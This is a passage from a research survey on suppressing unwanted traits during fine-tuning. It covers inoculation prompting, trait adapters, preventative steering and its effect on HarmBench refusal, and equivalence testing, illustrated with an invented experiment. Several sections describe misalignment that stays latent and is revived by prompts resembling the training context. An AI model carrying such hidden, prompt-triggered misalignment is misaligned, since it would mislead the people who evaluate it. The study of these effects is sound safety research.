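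*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt revives the suppressed behaviour more strongly when the activations it produces are closer to those of the inoculation context. This similarity predicts the effect better than similarity between the texts does. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moved inoculation to an earlier stage of training, using an invented token. Every cue that contained the token raised misalignment, and prompts that negated it often did too.

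These results weaken the evidence that a model can learn the target behaviour without the broad change. The fine-tuned model has still learned the misalignment but shows it only under certain prompts. Misalignment may also drop after inoculation partly because the training and test prompts differ, which could make a model show any learned trait less often.

Riché and colleagues tried to avoid this by replacing the prompt with a LoRA adapter trained only on the unwanted trait. They kept this adapter attached and frozen while they trained a second adapter on the task, then discarded the first. This method suppressed the unwanted trait more strongly than inoculation prompting did, and far fewer prompts could revive it. However, it also preserved less of the wanted trait. Two modified versions preserved more, but with them some prompts could again revive the unwanted trait.

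In the study's matched controls, a random adapter of the same size was no better than ordinary training. An adapter for an unrelated trait reduced both the wanted and the unwanted trait in several setups, but it suppressed the unwanted trait much less than the proper adapter did. Some of the suppression may therefore come simply from removing something that was present throughout training.

In one setup, all the training answers were in French written in a cipher. With an adapter for the cipher attached, the model learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher, even though it never saw plain French during this training. It presumably helped that the model already knew French, so training only had to make it more likely to answer in French.

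### Activity that nobody named

Most of these methods protect something the experimenter has already named, and the usual tests measure the same thing, so other activity could change unnoticed. In *follow up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi recommend the method because it preserves accuracy on MMLU. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested its effect on refusal in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*.

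They fine-tuned three models on examples of hallucination or sycophancy, with steering at various strengths. The table compares no steering with the strongest steering. All figures are percentages. "Attack success" is the share of harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark that the model carried out. Without steering, the models showed the trained trait at 89% to 100%.

| Model | Trait in the examples | Trait after steering | Attack success, no steering | Attack success, steering |
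|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion | Hallucination | 94.6 | 61.0 | 22.0 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | Hallucination | 77.3 | 72.3 | 4.4 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | Hallucination | 70.0 | 91.2 | 6.3 |
| Llama, 8 billion | Sycophancy | 27.9 | 8.2 | 11.9 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | Sycophancy | 59.8 | 20 | 14 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | Sycophancy | 76.4 | 48 | 48 |

MMLU accuracy varied by at most 2.1 points as the researchers changed the steering strength, and the answers stayed coherent, so neither measure would have revealed the large changes in refusal. A single safety test would not have been enough either, because steering against sycophancy left the larger Qwen model's attack success at 48% but raised its compliance with another set of unsafe requests from 42% to 59%.

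Tang and colleagues conclude that the hallucination direction affects refusal more than it affects hallucination. This comparison is uncertain because the trait scores started near their maximum, where a real weakening might barely show. Even without steering, training on the hallucination examples seems to have damaged refusal, so the steering may mainly have prevented that damage. Each figure comes from a single run. Steering with an unrelated direction of the same size would show whether the effect is specific to hallucination.

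Panwar and colleagues tried in 2020 to suppress attributes without specifying them. They gave their image network a second output, trained it on random labels that changed with every batch, and reversed that output's gradient before it reached the shared features. In the network trained to classify shapes, accuracy on background fell from 92.05% to 33.37%, about chance for three classes. Accuracy on colour fell from 51.25% to 17.94%, lower than the 26.83% the researchers got with the true colour labels.

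Random labels carry no information about colour or background, so the reversed gradient probably disturbs every feature that the main task doesn't protect. This may suppress those features rather than delete them. Results also varied on photographs of faces, which the researchers scored on a measure that reaches 1 when a network is perfect at its own task and a probe can read nothing else from it. The score rose from 0.7497 to 0.9069 on one collection of photographs, but only from 0.7846 to 0.7860 on another. The training did not require the researchers to name the attributes, but they could check its effect only on attributes for which they had labels.

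## A complete test for coupling

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a small language model on mathematics problems and wants to know whether this changes the model's internal estimate of the writer's age. This experiment and its results are invented to show how the methods described so far fit together in a single test.

### The design

The training stage is a fine-tuning run that rewards correct final answers, which are the target behaviour. The off-target activity is the part of the activations that distinguishes a child's writing from an adult's. It counts as off-target only if it doesn't help with the answers. If most of the children's problems were easy, knowing the writer's age would help a little, and training would reward it directly. The experimenter therefore writes every problem twice, once in a child's voice and once in an adult's.

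The experimenter chooses the readouts before training anything. A linear probe and a tree probe, each with a control task, measure the age information in one layer. Asking the model directly about the writer's age measures what reaches the output. The experimenter also writes down the test problems, the number of seeds and the largest change that would not matter. Otherwise, the experimenter could try many layers and probes and report only the most striking result. Samanta and colleagues similarly fixed the tree probe's settings before seeing its test scores, set their detection thresholds on separate inputs, and kept the seeds from their pilot runs out of the final averages.

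The matched control uses the same problems and the same number of training steps, but rewards the model for copying the last sentence of each problem. The two kinds of training may still disrupt the model by different amounts. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, notes that a random edit to activations may do much less damage than a real edit of the same size. Ferrara proposes matching the damage instead, but achieved this for only one of eight models. For fine-tuning, the experimenter could adjust the control until it raises the loss on ordinary text by as much as the mathematics training does.

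For each seed, both runs start from the same weights and see the problems in the same order, so subtracting one result from the other removes much of the variation they share. The number of independent repetitions is the number of seeds, however many test problems each model answers. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), two runs of one design that differed only in their seed had losses 0.013 apart, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference (−0.021 to −0.005) excluded zero. That interval presumably accounts only for variation from the choice of test text. An experimenter with one run per condition could easily have attributed such a difference to the training target.

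### Testing for the absence of an effect

Before fine-tuning, the linear probe identifies the writer's age group with an accuracy of 0.82, where guessing would give 0.5. Averaged over ten seeds, accuracy falls to 0.74 after the mathematics training and to 0.80 after the control training. The change attributable to the target is therefore 0.74 − 0.80, or −0.06. The ten paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.03. With $\bar d$ as their average, $s$ as their standard deviation and $n$ as the number of pairs, the 90% confidence interval is

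$$\bar d \pm t_{n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} = -0.06 \pm 1.833\times\frac{0.03}{\sqrt{10}}$$

or −0.077 to −0.043. Here $t_{n-1}$ is the value that a $t$ distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom exceeds 5% of the time. The experimenter had decided in advance that a change of up to 0.02 in either direction would not matter. The whole interval lies outside this margin, so the mathematics training and the age information are coupled.

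Suppose the attributable change had been only −0.005. An ordinary significance test would give a p-value of 0.61, but this would not show that the training had no effect. A non-significant result can mean either that the effect is negligible or that the experiment was too small to detect it. With only three seeds and the same standard deviation, even the drop of 0.06 would not be significant (p = 0.07).

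This mistake is common. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, almost all of which had relied on a non-significant result. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which examines whether compressed models perform as well as the originals, stated in advance that "we will not interpret failure to reject a difference as equivalence".

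No experiment of this kind can show that an effect is exactly zero. *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect’s absence in psychology* argues that an effect of exactly zero would be surprising in human populations, and the same is probably true for most activities that share weights in a network. A more useful aim is to show that the effect is too small to matter.

Equivalence testing does this by reversing the usual null hypothesis. The experimenter assumes that the effect is at least as large as the margin and tries to reject that assumption. This takes two one-sided tests, one against an effect of −0.02 or lower and one against 0.02 or higher. If both reject at the 5% level, the effect is equivalent to zero within the margin. Checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.02 and 0.02 gives the same result. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test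 leaves 5% in one tail.

With ten seeds, an effect of −0.005 gives an interval of −0.022 to 0.012. The interval includes both zero and values below −0.02, so the result is undecided. With 20 seeds, the same effect and standard deviation give an interval of −0.017 to 0.007. This is inside the margin, so the experimenter can call the two activities independent within ±0.02, at least in this direction.

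An effect can also differ significantly from zero and still be too small to matter. If the effect measured with 40 seeds were −0.010, its 95% interval would just exclude zero and its 90% interval would be −0.018 to −0.002. Maths training would then have changed the age information, but by less than the margin.

#### How many seeds

Lakens gives a formula for the number of observations that an equivalence test needs. In its paired form, for an 80% chance of success when the true effect is zero, it is approximately

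$$n \approx \left(\frac{(1.645+1.282)\,s}{m}\right)^2$$

where $m$ is the margin. With $s = 0.03$ and $m = 0.02$, this gives 19.3, so the experimenter needs about 20 seeds. Ten seeds would establish independence only about a quarter of the time, even if the true effect were exactly zero. The experimenter should do this calculation first, because adding seeds until the interval fits would raise the chance of a false conclusion.

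Real training can be much noisier than this. Samanta and colleagues trained 30 networks with the encoder unfrozen and no penalty on B. The linear probe's AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.123 across seeds, compared with 0.030 in the runs that also penalised B. The paired differences must therefore have a standard deviation of at least 0.093, so showing that an effect is within ±0.02 would require at least 185 seeds. Thirty seeds were enough to detect the effect they observed because it was far larger than 0.02.

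#### An undecided case in language models

Ong and colleagues treated a steering side effect as zero if it was not significant, as was the case for half to two thirds of the pairs they tested. Their design could typically detect only effects of about 0.10 to 0.12 points or larger, so many of these pairs may have weaker couplings.

A steering direction's similarity to the refusal direction did not predict its effect on refusal, with correlations of −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11 in the three models. The 95% intervals excluded any positive correlation above 0.19. This is enough to reject the usual safety check, which depends on a clear positive correlation. But an equivalence test could not show that the correlation was within ±0.2 of zero in any of the three models, so a moderate negative correlation remains possible.

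Besides equivalence tests, Halsey's *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* (2025) recommends credible intervals for ruling out a meaningful effect, and likelihood ratios or Bayes factors for weighing the evidence that there is no effect. A Bayes factor compares how well the data fit an effect of zero with how well they fit a specified range of other effects. The experimenter has to justify that range, just as they would have to justify the margin in an equivalence test.

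### Choosing the margin

The result of an equivalence test can depend entirely on the margin. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* compared ten pairs of designs for language models that send each token through only some of their parts. Five pairs were equivalent with a margin of 0.02 in the loss, and all ten were with a margin of 0.03. The study also included a design expected to differ, to check that the test could fail. The 90% interval for its difference in loss was −0.041 to −0.025, so it failed at 0.03 but would have passed at 0.05, the widest margin in the study.

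Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, suggest deriving the margin from the theory under test. In their example, a drug halves a muscle's force, and acidification might explain this if the pH fell by about 0.3. They set the margin at a third of that, ±0.1. If the measured change in pH is equivalent to zero within this margin, acidification is not a sufficient explanation. The margin of ±0.02 in the invented experiment could be set in a similar way. If the overlap in weights predicts a drop of about 0.06, a change smaller than a third of that would count against the prediction.

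The margin can also be based on measurement noise. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) compared linear probes with more flexible ones and set its margin at ±0.03, twice a tolerance it had measured for differences between layers. This avoids treating noise as a finding, but a change larger than the noise may still be unimportant.

If there is no theoretical or practical basis for choosing a margin, Lakens proposes using the smallest effect that the available resources could reliably detect. For ten seeds and a standard deviation of 0.03, that would be roughly ±0.03. However, running fewer seeds widens the margin, so larger effects can count as "independent". Whatever the basis for the margin, reporting the interval lets readers apply their own.

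### Checking that the readout can detect a change

A readout that never changes will pass any equivalence test. The experimenter therefore needs a known positive, a case where the activity certainly changed. In the invented experiment, this could be an extra run that penalises the age information directly. If the probes show no drop after that run, the absence of a drop after the mathematics training is not evidence that the age information was unaffected.

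Ferrara's study shows both the value and the limits of this check. Ferrara altered the internal activity of eight open models and asked each model whether anything had changed. In sham trials, Ferrara asked the same question without altering anything. Over 11,216 pairs of trials, the models' answers separated real changes from shams with an AUROC of 0.5007, and an equivalence test put any advantage over chance below 0.15 percentage points. A model fine-tuned to report such changes classified all 100 altered trials and all 100 shams correctly in the same procedure, so the method could detect a real ability. Linear probes on the activations of two of the models without this fine-tuning also detected the changes, with accuracies of 95.8% and 75.0%.

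But one of the eight models, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the same answer on every trial that could be scored, so its AUROC had to be exactly 0.5, whatever happened inside it. Its confidence in that answer still differed between altered and sham trials, with an AUROC of 0.647. Equivalence on one readout therefore does not establish equivalence on another, even within the same reply. The narrow bound also comes from thousands of trials on only eight models, so it describes those models better than it describes language models in general.

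### Intervening, restoring and repeating

The results so far show only that training the target changes the age information. To test whether the age information also affects mathematics performance, the experimenter removes the age directions from the activations while the model solves problems. As a comparison, the experimenter removes directions for an unrelated property, such as British or American spelling, using an edit that has a similar effect on ordinary text. Suppose removing the age directions changes mathematics accuracy by −0.004 relative to the comparison, with a 90% interval of −0.011 to 0.003. If the margin is again ±0.02, the model does not need the age information to solve the problems. Steering towards "child" and "adult" at several moderate strengths tests whether strengthening the age activity affects accuracy, and probes on later layers test whether the removed information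 has returned.

The experimenter should also intervene on the target's internal activity without changing any weights. If steering the original model towards careful calculation lowers the probe's reading of age, one activity affects the other while the model runs. If only training has this effect, the weight changes are the more likely cause. Repeating the training after freezing the weights that both activities use most would test that explanation.

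Recovery matters most if the model stops answering the question about age. The experimenter could train the model briefly on a few age questions and test it on others. To rule out a false recovery, the test should include texts that give no clue to the writer's age. The experimenter should also try the same training on a model that never learned to answer age questions.

A recovery test also needs a known positive. With the encoder frozen, Samanta and colleagues restored both the bias and the output weights for B. This returned the AUROC to its exact value before suppression, 0.853, confirming that the old readout still worked on the unchanged internal state. Restoring the weights alone gave only 0.557, so that result would have been misleading on its own.

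Finally, the experimenter repeats the measurements on new inputs, such as letters and product reviews, and under several system prompts. The inoculated models that Dubiński and colleagues tested looked almost normal until a prompt resembled their training. If a result holds only for mathematics problems, the conclusion should be limited to them.

### From results to conclusions

The table gives the pattern that supports each conclusion and a result that would overturn it. "Changes" means the 90% interval, after subtracting the matched control, lies entirely outside the margin. "Does not change" means the interval lies entirely inside the margin. A is the target behaviour and B is the off-target activity.

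| Conclusion | Pattern of results | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent within the margin | Training A does not change B, and intervening on either does not change the other. The readouts pass their known positives. | A change outside the margin with new seeds, new inputs or a more sensitive readout |
| Silenced at the output | The model stops reporting B, but new probes read B as well as after control training. A small repair restores the report only where B is present. | The same repair works equally well on a model that never learned to report B |
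| Weakened inside | New probes read B less well than after control training, but better than chance. | A different kind of probe reads B as well as after control training, so the information only changed form |
| Entangled | Training A changes B, and removing B changes A. Both effects depend on weights or directions that A and B share. | A method that teaches A equally well without changing B, or removes B without changing A |
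| Coupled in one direction | Training A changes B, but weakening or strengthening B does not change A, or the reverse. | A more complete edit, which also stops later layers from restoring B, changes A |
| Undecided | A 90% interval crosses the edge of the margin. | A larger experiment, planned in advance, with an interval wholly inside or outside the margin |

In the invented experiment, with the drop of 0.06, the age information is weakened inside the system and the coupling runs in one direction. Both can be true because the first describes what happened to B and the second describes which activity affects which. "Silenced" and "weakened" can also both be true, if the report disappears and the probe scores fall. None of the patterns proves that the information was deleted.

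The hardest conclusion to support is that two activities are entangled, because it requires that no method can separate them. A careful report would therefore list the methods that failed.

These conclusions apply to only one starting model, because the seeds changed only the fine-tuning. A model with different pretraining might store age information in different weights and give a different result.

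### Activity that nobody can read

The test cannot measure an activity that has no readout, and such activities may be common. Ong and colleagues studied 67 behaviours in three models, and linear probes could reliably detect only 42, 37 and 46 of them in the models' activations. For the rest, the experimenter would have had to rely on the output alone. Activities that nobody has thought of have neither a readout nor an output score.

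This also makes Levin's proposal hard to test as it stands. If an experiment showed that mathematics training weakened a model's age information, a supporter of the proposal could reply that age information is not one of the model's intrinsic motivations. Finding one unaffected activity would not settle the question either, because others could still be coupled to the target. To make the proposal testable, its supporters would have to name an activity and a way to measure it before anyone trains the model.

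Unsupervised feature comparison is a partial answer, because the experimenter does not have to name the activity first. The experimenter can train a sparse autoencoder on the original model, then use it to calculate the difference between each mathematics run and its paired control for thousands of features. The same autoencoder works for all the runs because they start from the same model. If the models were pretrained separately, the experimenter would first need a way to match their features.

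With 10,000 features, tests at the 5% level would flag about 500 even if none had changed, so the experimenter has to correct for the number of tests, then check the features that remain significant using new seeds. Each confirmed feature then serves as a readout in the full test, including the interventions. The interventions are necessary because, as Vetter and colleagues found, the features that change most are often not the ones that affect behaviour.

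The same procedure is much less useful for showing that nothing else changed. That claim requires every feature to pass an equivalence test. If 100 unrelated features each had an 80% chance of passing, the chance that all passed would be about two in ten billion. A more realistic claim would be that at least a stated share of the features stayed within the margin.

The dictionary can also miss a change completely. If reconstruction error rises more after the target training than after the control training, the target training may have caused a change that the dictionary cannot express. An equal error is less informative, because autoencoders are trained mainly to reduce squared error, and representing a weak signal reduces it very little. After Samanta and colleagues trained only the other outputs, B's encoding had about 1/6,400 of its original squared length, so giving B its own feature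 would have barely reduced an autoencoder's error. The tree probe still detected B, but it had labels marking which inputs contained B.
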